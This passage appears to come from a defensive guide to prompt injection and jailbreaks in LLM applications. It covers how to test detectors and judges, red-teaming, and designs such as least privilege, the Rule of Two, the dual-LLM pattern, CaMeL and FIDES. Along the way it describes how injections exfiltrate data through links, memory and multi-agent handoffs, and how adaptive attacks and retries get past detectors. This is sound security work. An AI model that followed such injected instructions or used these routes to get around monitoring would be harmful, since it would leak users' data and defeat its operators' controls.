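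The operator should report recall for each attack family, because a high average can hide a family that the detector misses entirely. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a 2025 survey of jailbreak guardrails, offers a model for the jailbreak part of the test. The survey's own test set includes 1,000 prompts that users had shared online, 600 multi-turn attacks and 315 prompts in Bengali, along with harmless prompts that look harmful.

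Injection tests should place the attack inside a realistic document. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that a detector has to find an indirect injection within a host document, so a test on the instruction alone doesn't measure that ability. The paper also warns about attacks that receive a very low score, because the application will treat it as strong evidence that the text is safe.

Software between the document and the detector can change the planted text. One of Liu's two agent collections rewraps long lines when it formats a tool's output, so a search for the original attack string would miss some injected outputs. Liu avoided this by comparing each tool's output with and without the attack, and operators can do the same with a copy of their application.

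The test attacks should also cover every kind of text the application handles. One detector in Shire and Kim's tests caught nearly all attacks in other material but only 43.5% of those in programming material.

### Prompts that the detector has already seen

Public lists are the easiest source of attacks for testing a detector, but developers also train detectors on them. A survey of prompt security, also titled *SoK*, gathered 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources into one public data set. According to *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), the popular collections rely on old templates such as DAN, which many detectors have learned to recognise, and a detector that only flags suspicious words can score well on these collections.

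*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard did best on the public prompts, with 91.0% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Young acknowledges that this drop doesn't prove the model had trained on the public prompts. The new prompts were also harder, because most of them presented a harmful request as business or research. The paper reports a total of 1,445 prompts, but its five sources add up to 1,545.

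Young recommends choosing guard models with a small gap in accuracy between the two sets, but a model that does badly on both also has a small gap. The table lists three of the models with the highest accuracy on new prompts.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, small | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
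| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |

Granite Guardian 3.3 has a gap of 38 points, compared with 6.5 for its predecessor. It still looks like the better choice for most operators, because the differences between the two on new prompts are within the margin of error and version 3.3 wrongly blocked far fewer harmless ones.

An operator can reduce the problem by testing with some attacks it has written itself and kept private, and with attacks that appeared after the detector's release.

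### Collecting harmless prompts

The operator needs two separate sets of harmless prompts. The first is a random sample of the application's real traffic, which shows how often the detector would interrupt ordinary work. Someone should read the prompts it flags, because a few may be real attacks.

The second set contains difficult but harmless prompts: short stories with villains, a security class's questions about malware, a teacher asking what DAN was, and an employee forwarding a warning about phishing. These show which users will get most of the false alarms. A combined false alarm rate would describe neither set, since it would depend on how many difficult prompts the operator happened to write.

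Ordinary public text cannot replace the first set. ProtectAI v2, one of the detectors in Liu's test, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in the AgentDojo tasks.

Taking attacks from one source and harmless prompts from another causes a different error. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) assembled 18 data sets, of which six contained only attacks and five only harmless text. A classifier trained on such a mixture can learn to recognise the source of a text by its length or formatting. The paper therefore also tests detectors on whole data sets kept out of training. An operator comparing detectors can get some of the same benefit by writing a harmless prompt to match each attack in format and subject.

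### Setting the threshold

Most detectors give each text a score, and the operator chooses the score above which to raise an alarm. A practical starting point is the number of alarms staff can investigate. Suppose pupils send the tutor 20,000 prompts a month and a teacher can look into 20 alarms. The school can then tolerate a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. With 5,000 harmless prompts from its logs, it would set the threshold at the score that only five of them exceed.

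The school must then measure recall and false alarms on prompts that it did not use to set the threshold. The threshold will fit the peculiarities of the 5,000 prompts used to set it, so testing on those prompts would make the detector look better than it is. Variants of one attack should also stay together, either in the prompts used to set the threshold or in those used for the final test. If a persona prompt is in the first set and its paraphrase is in the second, the final test partly repeats an attack that the threshold was fitted to.

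An operator should set the threshold again after a vendor updates its detector, because the best threshold can differ between versions. Shire and Kim trained the same type of model five times, changing only the random starting point, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

### How many prompts are enough

If a detector catches 19 of 20 attacks, its recall in the test is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 99%. If it catches 190 of 200, the interval narrows to about 91–97%. These intervals assume independent prompts, and a hundred paraphrases of five attacks give far less information than a hundred different attacks.

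Young's 145 new prompts give a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. That is precise enough to confirm Qwen3Guard's large drop, but not to rank the three models in the table above.

Measuring the false alarm rate takes many more prompts because the rates that matter are so low. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 harmless prompts with no alarms. If 5 of 5,000 fresh harmless prompts raise an alarm, the true rate could be between about 0.03% and 0.23%. Harmless prompts are easy to collect from logs, so the harmless set can be much larger than the attack set.

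### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose an application receives a million prompts, and one in a thousand is an attack. Its detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are real, or about 9%. The detector is wrong about just one harmless prompt in a hundred, but there are 999 harmless prompts for every attack. In general, if *π* is the share of attacks in the traffic, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real, called precision, is:

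precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If one prompt in a hundred were an attack, about 49% of the alarms would be real. If one in ten thousand were an attack, about 1% would be real. For half of the alarms to be real when one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, with recall unchanged.

A test at a 1% false-positive rate can still be too lenient. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that Meta's original Prompt Guard, at its default setting, caught 22.8% of injections and flagged 3% of harmless inputs. PromptShield's developers doubted that any model provider would accept blocking that much harmless use. At those rates, if one input in a thousand were an attack, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real.

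The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does with flagged prompts. If it blocks them, 9,990 people with harmless questions get no answer. If it sends them to a slower and more accurate detector, the operator has to check 10,940 prompts a second time, about 1% of its traffic, and most of the affected users notice only a delay.

### What retries do to a good detector

If a detector misses each attempt with a probability of 5%, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets past it is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. That chance is 51.2% after 14 attempts and about 92% after 50. With a miss rate of 1%, an attacker needs 69 attempts for a better-than-even chance. The attacker may need more attempts to succeed, because the model may not comply with a prompt that gets past the detector.

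Repeated attempts are usually not independent, and assuming they are can make an estimate too high or too low. Many detectors give an identical text the same score every time, so resending a text that was caught achieves nothing. Attacks also differ in how hard they are to detect. If a detector always misses the same 5% of attacks and always catches the rest, its miss rate is 5%, but repeating a caught attack never helps, so the attacker has to find a different one.

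Chouldechova and colleagues observed this mixture in a model's refusals. They sent the 160 prompts from the other team's study to Llama 2 without any jailbreak and sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the prompts, compared with the 31% the other team had reported for single attempts. If every prompt had had a 31% chance on each attempt, nearly all of them would have succeeded within 50, so some prompts must have had almost no chance. The two studies used different settings and judges, so the comparison is rough. Still, the 83% is close to the 88% the other team reported for its best jailbreak, which suggests that some elaborate attacks owe much of their success to repetition.

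An attacker who learns from each failure succeeds more often than if each attempt were independent. But failed attempts raise alarms, and an operator who suspends an account after several alarms limits how many attempts the attacker can make. A test should therefore report how often attackers succeed within one attempt, within ten, and within as many as a real attacker could make before someone noticed.

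### Scoring a success

An operator can often check whether an injection or a leak succeeded, for example by searching the server's records for the invented client's address. For a jailbreak, someone has to judge whether the answer was harmful, and weak judging has inflated many published attack rates.

Early studies often counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success. One had claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vague or incoherent. Their scoring method, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether the answer refused, then rate how specific and how convincing it was. The two ratings run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

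score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. An answer rated 3 for being specific and 5 for being convincing scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75.

Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers and compared the median ratings with several automatic scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated jailbreak success by 0.48 on average. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier each overstated it by 0.01, while OpenAI's moderation service understated it by 0.16. Searching for refusal phrases also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, partly because jailbreaks that overcame refusals often made the answers worse, so the model complied without being useful. Zhu and colleagues found in 2026 that strong models lose less ability under jailbreaks, so the gap between complying and helping is probably smaller for them.

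*JailMeter* (2026) compared eight scoring methods. Detailed instructions for the judge worked much better than a short prompt, and StrongREJECT was fairly accurate. A Llama Guard model and the simple judging prompt from Shen and colleagues' DAN study failed to recognise successful jailbreaks, so a weak judge can also make attacks look less effective than they are.

Even a good judge can mislead when successes are rare. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful and, by the paper's counts, found only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%. (The paper gives 22% as the share of harmless answers, but it also reports that the least harmful ratings were the most common.) Some of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request. When nearly all the answers are refusals, even a small false-positive rate produces mostly false successes,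 just as a detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare.

Four other judges did little better than guessing on these answers. They would do better in ordinary use, because this set contained only answers that one judge had already flagged and left out all the obvious refusals it had passed. But the judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so adding judges doesn't replace reading a sample of answers.

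Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the distortion. If *α* is the true success rate, *TPR* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *FPR* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate is on average:

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

With a true rate of 1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the measured rate is about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. An operator can estimate the TPR and FPR by having people label a few hundred answers, including some that the judge passed. These estimates apply only to the model that produced the answers. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, a judge that is right 80% of the time on two equally vulnerable systems measures an ASR of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

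### Measuring the whole system

The operator should run the same attacks several times with the detector on and several times with it off, because the results vary by chance. If the model already refuses nearly every attack, as four of the six models did in Pratap and colleagues' audit, the detector can add little except false alarms.

False alarms also accumulate over an agent's task. If an agent reads 20 texts per job and the detector wrongly flags 1% of texts, about 18% of jobs will have at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. In Liu's AgentDojo test, where tasks had about 3.5 tool outputs each, Sheltron flagged 10.6% of harmless outputs and would have stopped 28.9% of tasks. The building firm should therefore count how many ordinary jobs the assistant still finishes with the detector on.

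Some failures appear only when the detector and the application run together. Young found that two guard models answered the harmful request instead of labelling it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. If the application treats any reply other than "unsafe" as permission to continue, each of these responses lets a harmful request through. The test should include cases where the guard returns nonsense, returns nothing or takes too long.

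### Reading a vendor's detection rate

A claim such as "99% detection" gives recall but not the false-positive rate. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's own benchmark, found that published results for competing products most often included recall or F1 and least often the false-positive rate.

F1 depends on the share of attacks in the test, because precision does. The detector in the million-prompt example would score 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, but about 0.16 on the traffic in that example. Some vendors report how well a detector's scores rank attacks above harmless prompts across all thresholds. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates this ranking from the decision an application has to make, which is whether to allow or block a prompt under a limit on false alarms. A buyer should ask for recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate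 for each family of attack, and for the number of prompts used to calculate each figure. The vendor should also supply examples of the harmless texts it tested, because published guard-model scores vary greatly with the choice of those texts.

A detection rate depends just as much on the attacks used to measure it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally been evaluated at attack success rates near zero. A detection rate on a fixed list of attacks is therefore best read as an upper limit on the rate against a determined attacker. It is still a fair estimate for people who copy prompts from websites, who may be most of the attackers a school meets. The same caution applies to injection rates in system cards, even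 when the developer states how many attempts it allowed.

### Outside testers and bug bounties

Red-teaming, in which people attack a system on its owner's behalf, can uncover weaknesses that nobody thought to put in the test set. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who broke every scenario that a fixed set of attacks had failed to break. A smaller group can also find faults outside the detector, such as an attachment type that the application never sends to it.

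A bug bounty pays outsiders for each weakness they report. This attracts people with different habits and keeps testing going after launch, but the detector's owner has little control over what they try. If nobody reports a weakness, the result is hard to interpret unless the owner knows how many people took part and for how long.

Neither method yields a reliable success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much red-teaming as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure is possible without measuring how often it happens. One successful theft shows the building firm that a route is open, but one tester may have more successes than another only because they worked longer.

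For the building firm, hiring an outside tester for a few days would be more realistic than running a public bounty. The tester would work on a copy of the assistant with invented clients. The firm should tell the tester which detector it uses and at what threshold, since a determined attacker may find out, and ask for a log of all attempts, including failed ones. Each successful attack becomes a new test case. If the firm also sends these cases to the detector's vendor, the vendor may train on them, and the firm will need new ones to test the next version.

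## Limiting what a successful injection can do

Some injections will get past any detector, so the operator also has to limit what the model can do when an injection succeeds. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so they hold no matter how persuasive the injected text is.

### Narrow permissions

The basic rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is that each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a login is too coarse a control for agents, because a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

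The quickest way to set up the building firm's mail assistant is to give it the employee's own login. It can then open sick notes and password-reset messages even when the employee asks about one invoice. The firm could instead give it an account that can read a single folder of invoices and cannot send, move or delete anything. An attacker who took control of the model could then read the invoices but no other mail.

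Tools can be narrow too. A calendar tool that answers only "free" or "busy" keeps the purpose of a medical appointment out of the model's input, along with any instruction a stranger wrote in an invitation. A shop's order lookup should take the customer's identity from the login instead of from the model, so that no wording can make the tool fetch someone else's order.

### Separate sessions and the Rule of Two

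An email can influence a model only if its text reaches the model's input. An application can therefore read untrusted material in a separate session with few tools, then discard that session. The CV-screening tool could open a new session for each applicant and accept only a score from 1 to 10 from it. Hidden text might raise one applicant's score, but the session would contain no other applicant's CV to tamper with. Stored memory weakens this separation if it carries text from one session into the next.

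Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in a session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The properties are untrustworthy inputs [A], access to sensitive systems or private data [B], and the ability to change something or communicate externally [C]. They are adapted from Willison's lethal trifecta, but [C] is broader because it also covers actions such as deleting mail.

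Meta gives three ways to apply the rule to an email bot. The bot can read messages only from trusted senders, which removes [A]. It can work in a test environment without real mail, which removes [B]. Or it can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts [C]. The first option can still let in untrusted text, because a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email or lose control of an account.

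An agent's configuration may also change during a session. For example, the agent could search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences of injection, and says it does not replace least privilege. An assistant that answers public comments on a firm's website could satisfy the rule by having [A] and [C] without [B], but a commenter might still get it to publish something offensive.

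### Permitted destinations

The application's code can check every recipient, web address and upload account against a list the operator has approved, and refuse anything else. The list should specify accounts as well as servers, because Writer.com and Claude both had leaks through services they already allowed.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) recommends the same treatment for links and images. The chat window should make a link clickable only if it matches an approved pattern and leads to a site whose logs won't expose the address to an attacker. The simplest option for images is to load none from outside sources. The operator also has to switch off link previews in any program that receives the assistant's messages.

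Meta suggests a different restriction for a travel assistant that has to search the web. The assistant may open addresses that a trusted source returned, but not addresses that the model composed, so the model can't leak a client's name by adding it to an address. The source must be trustworthy because someone who supplied the links could learn something from which one the assistant opened.

Letting the assistant write freely to colleagues is risky even if the data stays inside the firm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that an attacker could use the assistant to ask a colleague to approve a sensitive action or ignore an alert.

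An injected prompt can also make the model trick the user into leaking data. Willison describes a model that tells the user to copy a block of scrambled text into a website in return for a funny picture. A list of permitted links doesn't prevent this. Willison is usually sceptical of using AI to detect attacks, but thinks a model that warns users about such requests might help, since a false warning does little harm.

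### Asking a person

The application can ask the employee to approve any action that the lists don't settle. In 2023 Willison predicted that this would fail in practice because of "dialog fatigue", in which users learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. This was a prediction rather than a measurement, but it is plausible. An employee who is asked to approve 40 actions a day makes 8,800 decisions over 220 working days a year, and perhaps one of those actions is an attack.

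Experts are vulnerable too. Willison (2025) mentions in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when he was tired from jet lag.

The firm should therefore ask for approval rarely, for example only when a message goes to a new recipient. Ordinary code should produce the request and show the full address, the exact text and any attachments, because a hijacked model could describe its action falsely. The code should first remove invisible characters, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a vigilant reviewer could miss data hidden in them. They add that reviewing by voice is harder than on a screen.

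### Filtering personal data on its way out

A personal-data filter searches outgoing text for information that should not leave. It should check web addresses, attachments and tool calls as well as the answer shown to the user.

The simplest filters look for patterns, such as 16 digits in a row for a payment card. Order numbers can also have 16 digits, so the filter can add a checksum, a calculation that valid numbers must satisfy. Card numbers use the Luhn check, which starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10.

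Payment companies publish 5555 5555 5555 4444 as a test number. Its last group contributes 4 + 8 + 4 + 8 = 24. In each of the other groups, doubling 5 gives 10, which becomes 1, so the group contributes 5 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 12. The total is 24 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 60, a multiple of 10, so the number passes. Changing the last digit to 5 would make the total 61, and the number would fail.

About one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the check, so it removes roughly 90% of the false alarms caused by order numbers. The check for international bank account numbers is stricter, and only about one random string in 97 passes it. Phone numbers and postal addresses have no checksum.

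Detecting names requires a model that labels words as people, places or companies. Such models can confuse a surname like Baker with the trade, and miss names unlike those in their training data. A bigger problem is that most business emails contain names for good reasons. The building firm could get more use from a rule based on its client list, allowing a client's details to go only to that client, the accountant or staff.

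The operator can also plant marker strings, often called canaries, in places that no legitimate answer would quote. For example, an invented client could have a unique reference number, and any outgoing message containing that number would be strong evidence of a leak. Markers produce few false alarms but often miss small thefts. If four of 200 files contain a marker, an attacker who takes five at random has about a 10% chance of taking at least one marked file.

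Filters that match words or patterns can miss data if the model spells out a number, translates or encodes a text, inserts invisible characters, splits a record over several messages, or puts it in a picture. A paraphrase can also identify a client without using any of the listed words. An attacker who controls the model's output can request such changes, so these filters are best at catching accidents and crude attacks. A limit on where the model can send data doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks messages to other destinations whatever form the data takes.

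### Willison's two-model pattern

The measures in this section limit what an agent can do after it has read the attacker's text. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the agent so that the part with the tools never reads that text. A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the actions, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

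Suppose the employee asks when the roofer's invoice is due.

1. The privileged model asks for the roofer's latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name $MAIL, and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the due date in $MAIL.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $DATE.
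4. The privileged model asks the controller to display a sentence that ends with $DATE, and the controller fills in the value.

If the email contains a hidden order to forward the mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it cannot forward anything. The employee might still see a false date. The protection depends on never giving the privileged model free text from the quarantined one. Willison allows an exception for answers that the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

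Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list this design as one of six patterns. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
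| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what a planned message contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Change the answer about its own document |
| Two models | A privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads | Falsify the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Falsify the values that the program uses |
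| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the earlier step, such as a database search |

Most of these patterns protect the choice of actions better than the data those actions use. Willison acknowledges this flaw in his own design in his post about CaMeL. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document and say that Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But anyone who can write in the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address, and the assistant then sends the document there.

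### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. The name stands for "capabilities for machine learning". The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the building firm, it might look like this:

```
mail = latest_mail(sender="site manager")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the reply address", mail)
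send_message(recipient=address, attachment=roof_plans)
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and attaches capabilities to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that capabilities record where a value came from (its sources) and who may read it (its readers). The address came from an email, so it keeps that email's label even after the quarantined model extracts it.

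Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a short function called a policy. The policy examines the call, its inputs and their capabilities, then allows or refuses the call. The policy for sending messages might accept an address from the firm's contact list and ask the employee about any other. It would also check that the recipient is allowed to read the roof plans. These checks don't require a model to recognise an attack.

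Willison also notes a privacy benefit. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer can do it, while the vendor's large model receives only the request.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole program before it runs. Their system converts the program into a map of its possible steps and checks the map against rules such as "nobody isolates a computer from the network without approval". If a path through the map breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path and revises the program. Checking in advance avoids stopping halfway through a job, but the map simplifies loops and may make the system reject some safe programs.

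### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is the general method behind CaMeL's capabilities. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a version from Microsoft called FIDES. Each piece of data has a confidentiality label, which can list who may read it, and an integrity label, which can list who may have written it. When the agent combines two texts *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

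readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Suppose Ana, Ben and a client may read a price list, but only Ana and Ben may read a cost estimate. Only Ana and Ben may then read a summary of both documents. If a roofer wrote part of the estimate, he also counts as a possible writer of the summary.

Costa and colleagues use these labels in two basic policies. The first allows an action with consequences only if everything that led to it is trusted. The second allows a message to be sent only if all its recipients are entitled to read everything in it. The second policy limits what an injected instruction can leak, but it doesn't prevent injection.

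A strict version would make an agent useless as soon as it read an email, because everything after that would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in variables, as Willison's controller does, but only when the data would lower the conversation's trust level.

The system can also show the planner a restricted answer. An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. For example, the quarantined model can first answer whether an email contains a meeting request. The planner sees only that answer. If it is yes, the planner asks for the details in a variable and passes them to the calendar. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, but an injection that changes the answer can still do harm if the question is whether to pay an invoice.

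Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that Liu also used. After removing misjudged cases, they counted 152 injected tasks that an ordinary agent had carried out. With policy checks, none succeeded.

### Gaps in the tracking

A system that tracks data can miss routes by which data influences a result. Garby, Gordon and Sands (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026) found two such leaks in CaMeL. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if a secret condition makes the program change it, but not if the condition makes the program leave it alone, so an unchanged value can reveal the secret. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover. Whether a run was blocked reveals one bit, and repeated runs can reveal more.

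*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which tags track the data but not which branch the program takes, so an observer can learn a secret from the branch. FIDES has a related limit by design, as its guarantee covers data that the agent passes on directly but not what an observer might infer from the order of its tool calls.

Individually protected agents can also form an unprotected system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each running CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and a third sent notifications. A planted instruction in the database had no effect on the first two. The coordinating agent then pasted its summary into a request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

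The repair sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On the paper's benchmark, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the repair. The benchmark attacks rarely exploited the gap that the repair closes, but a targeted attack could.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect in this way. A policy can check a call to send an email, but a click at a position on the screen might do anything. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add steps to a plan, but a fake cookie notice in an advertisement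 could steer the agent down a branch already in the plan.

*Twin Agent* (2026) relaxes the separation by having one agent explore untrusted material and send short hints to another, which acts on them. In experiments, far fewer attacks succeeded and the system kept much of its usefulness. The operator can adjust the balance between security and usefulness by changing how much the hints may contain. The paper offers no formal guarantee, so a stronger attack might get through.

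### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how many harmless AgentDojo tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The last column shows the share of tasks in which the right sequence of steps depends on what the agent reads.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
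| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four rows, the ordinary agent completed 84% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50%. FIDES did worst in travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o struggled to use variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

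Independent tests of CaMeL found a similar drop in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times with each of two models. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other, but it completed only 18 with each model when the policies were on. Because there were only 16 different tasks, these rates have margins of error of 20 percentage points or more.

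The policies added little measured protection in return. In the completed attack runs, 5 of 622 injections succeeded with the policies off and none of 588 with them on, so separating the two models stopped nearly all of these attacks by itself. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that the program would never contain. An attacker who targeted the values in the program instead of its steps would probably do better, and the policies are meant to stop such attacks.

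*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a test of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test, which may have lowered its score.

Better models should reduce part of this loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their version shrank as models improved, but they tested it without data policies, so their result concerns the difficulty of planning without seeing the data. A policy's refusal doesn't depend on the model's ability, which may be why both models that Garby and colleagues tested scored exactly 18 with the policies on.

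Policies can include exceptions. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose program can mark a particular piece of untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use. The model writes these exceptions before the agent reads any outside text, so an email cannot add one. With GPT-5.2 and its checks on, the agent completed 36 of 48 harmless runs. Across three models, the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

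### The mail assistant again

The table shows how each measure would affect the routes that the audit of the building firm's assistant found.

| Measure | Route it closes or narrows | What the assistant can no longer do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the invoice folder only | None, but less data can leak | Answer questions about other mail | Theft of invoices |
| Web search in a separate session without mail or memory | Search terms and page addresses | Look up a supplier while it reads that supplier's email | An employee pasting private text into the search session |
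| Messages only to listed addresses | Mail to strangers | Answer new customers | False messages to colleagues, or one client's data sent to another |
| Answers in plain text without images | Image addresses and clickable links | Show a photograph or a working link | Another program may turn an address into a link |
| Approval for each new recipient | Mail to strangers, if the employee notices | Write to new people overnight | A tired employee, or text hidden in the draft |
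| Personal-data filter | Card and bank numbers in their usual form | Send bank details without an exception | Reworded or encoded data |
| Memory only from what staff type | Instructions that an email plants for later | Remember facts from emails automatically | Text that staff paste in |
| Two models with labels | Steps that an email tries to add, and values that break a policy | Do whatever an email asks | False content in a summary |

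The firm could reasonably let the assistant read invoices and client mail, answer in plain text, and draft replies. The code would send messages without approval only to the accountant, and an employee would approve the rest. Web search would run in its own session. The firm could enforce all of this with account settings and ordinary code, without building a CaMeL interpreter. The labels become worthwhile if the assistant has to send many messages without approval.

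This configuration doesn't guarantee accurate answers. An email could still make the model report the wrong due date or leave out an important message, so staff should open the original before they act on anything that matters.

### Whether the cost is too high

A buyer could reasonably reject an assistant that completes a third of its tasks, especially now that the best models resist most injections without such limits. In 2023 Willison called his own two-model design "pretty bad". He expected it to make the assistant worse to use and much harder to build. One programming mistake that passed untrusted text to the privileged model would also undo the protection.

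How much usefulness an agent loses to such limits depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of models, so they recommend agents that do less. They expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because outside text should rarely determine which steps it takes. Costa and colleagues' figures support this, since outside text determined the steps in only 5% of their mail, calendar and file tasks. FIDES still lost 16 points on the mail, calendar and file tasks overall, which is a moderate loss.

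The objection is much stronger for an assistant that must carry out whatever a document or web page calls for. Garby and colleagues' exceptions allow some of those tasks, but each one also gives an attacker's text a permitted use. The two successful attacks on their agent came from a task that told it to read a file and pay as the file instructed. The attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Labels cannot distinguish the attacker's request from the original, because the user had asked the agent to trust the file. Garby and colleagues note that several other systems have the same limit.

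The building firm already has this problem. Someone posing as the roofer can send a convincing invoice that lists a new bank account and contains no hidden instruction, and an employee could pay it as easily as an agent could. Before paying into a new account, the firm should call the roofer on a number it already has.

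## Handling an attack that got through

Suppose the building firm never moved web search into a separate session, and a filter finds the reference number of the firm's invented client in a web address the mail assistant has just opened. No legitimate task would have put the number there.

The firm should first switch off web search and every other way the assistant can send data out, which takes seconds and destroys no evidence. It should leave the suspicious emails, the assistant's memory and the conversation unchanged until someone has copied them.

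### Preserving what the model read

The investigator needs the full text that the model received and produced, in order. That includes the system prompt, the employee's messages, any retrieved documents and memory entries, and every tool call with its inputs and results. Asking the assistant the same question again is a poor substitute, because the model may respond differently and the attacker may have changed a web page since.

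In this example, the record might contain five entries.

| Entry | What it contains | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's question | When is the roofer's invoice due? | Nothing unusual |
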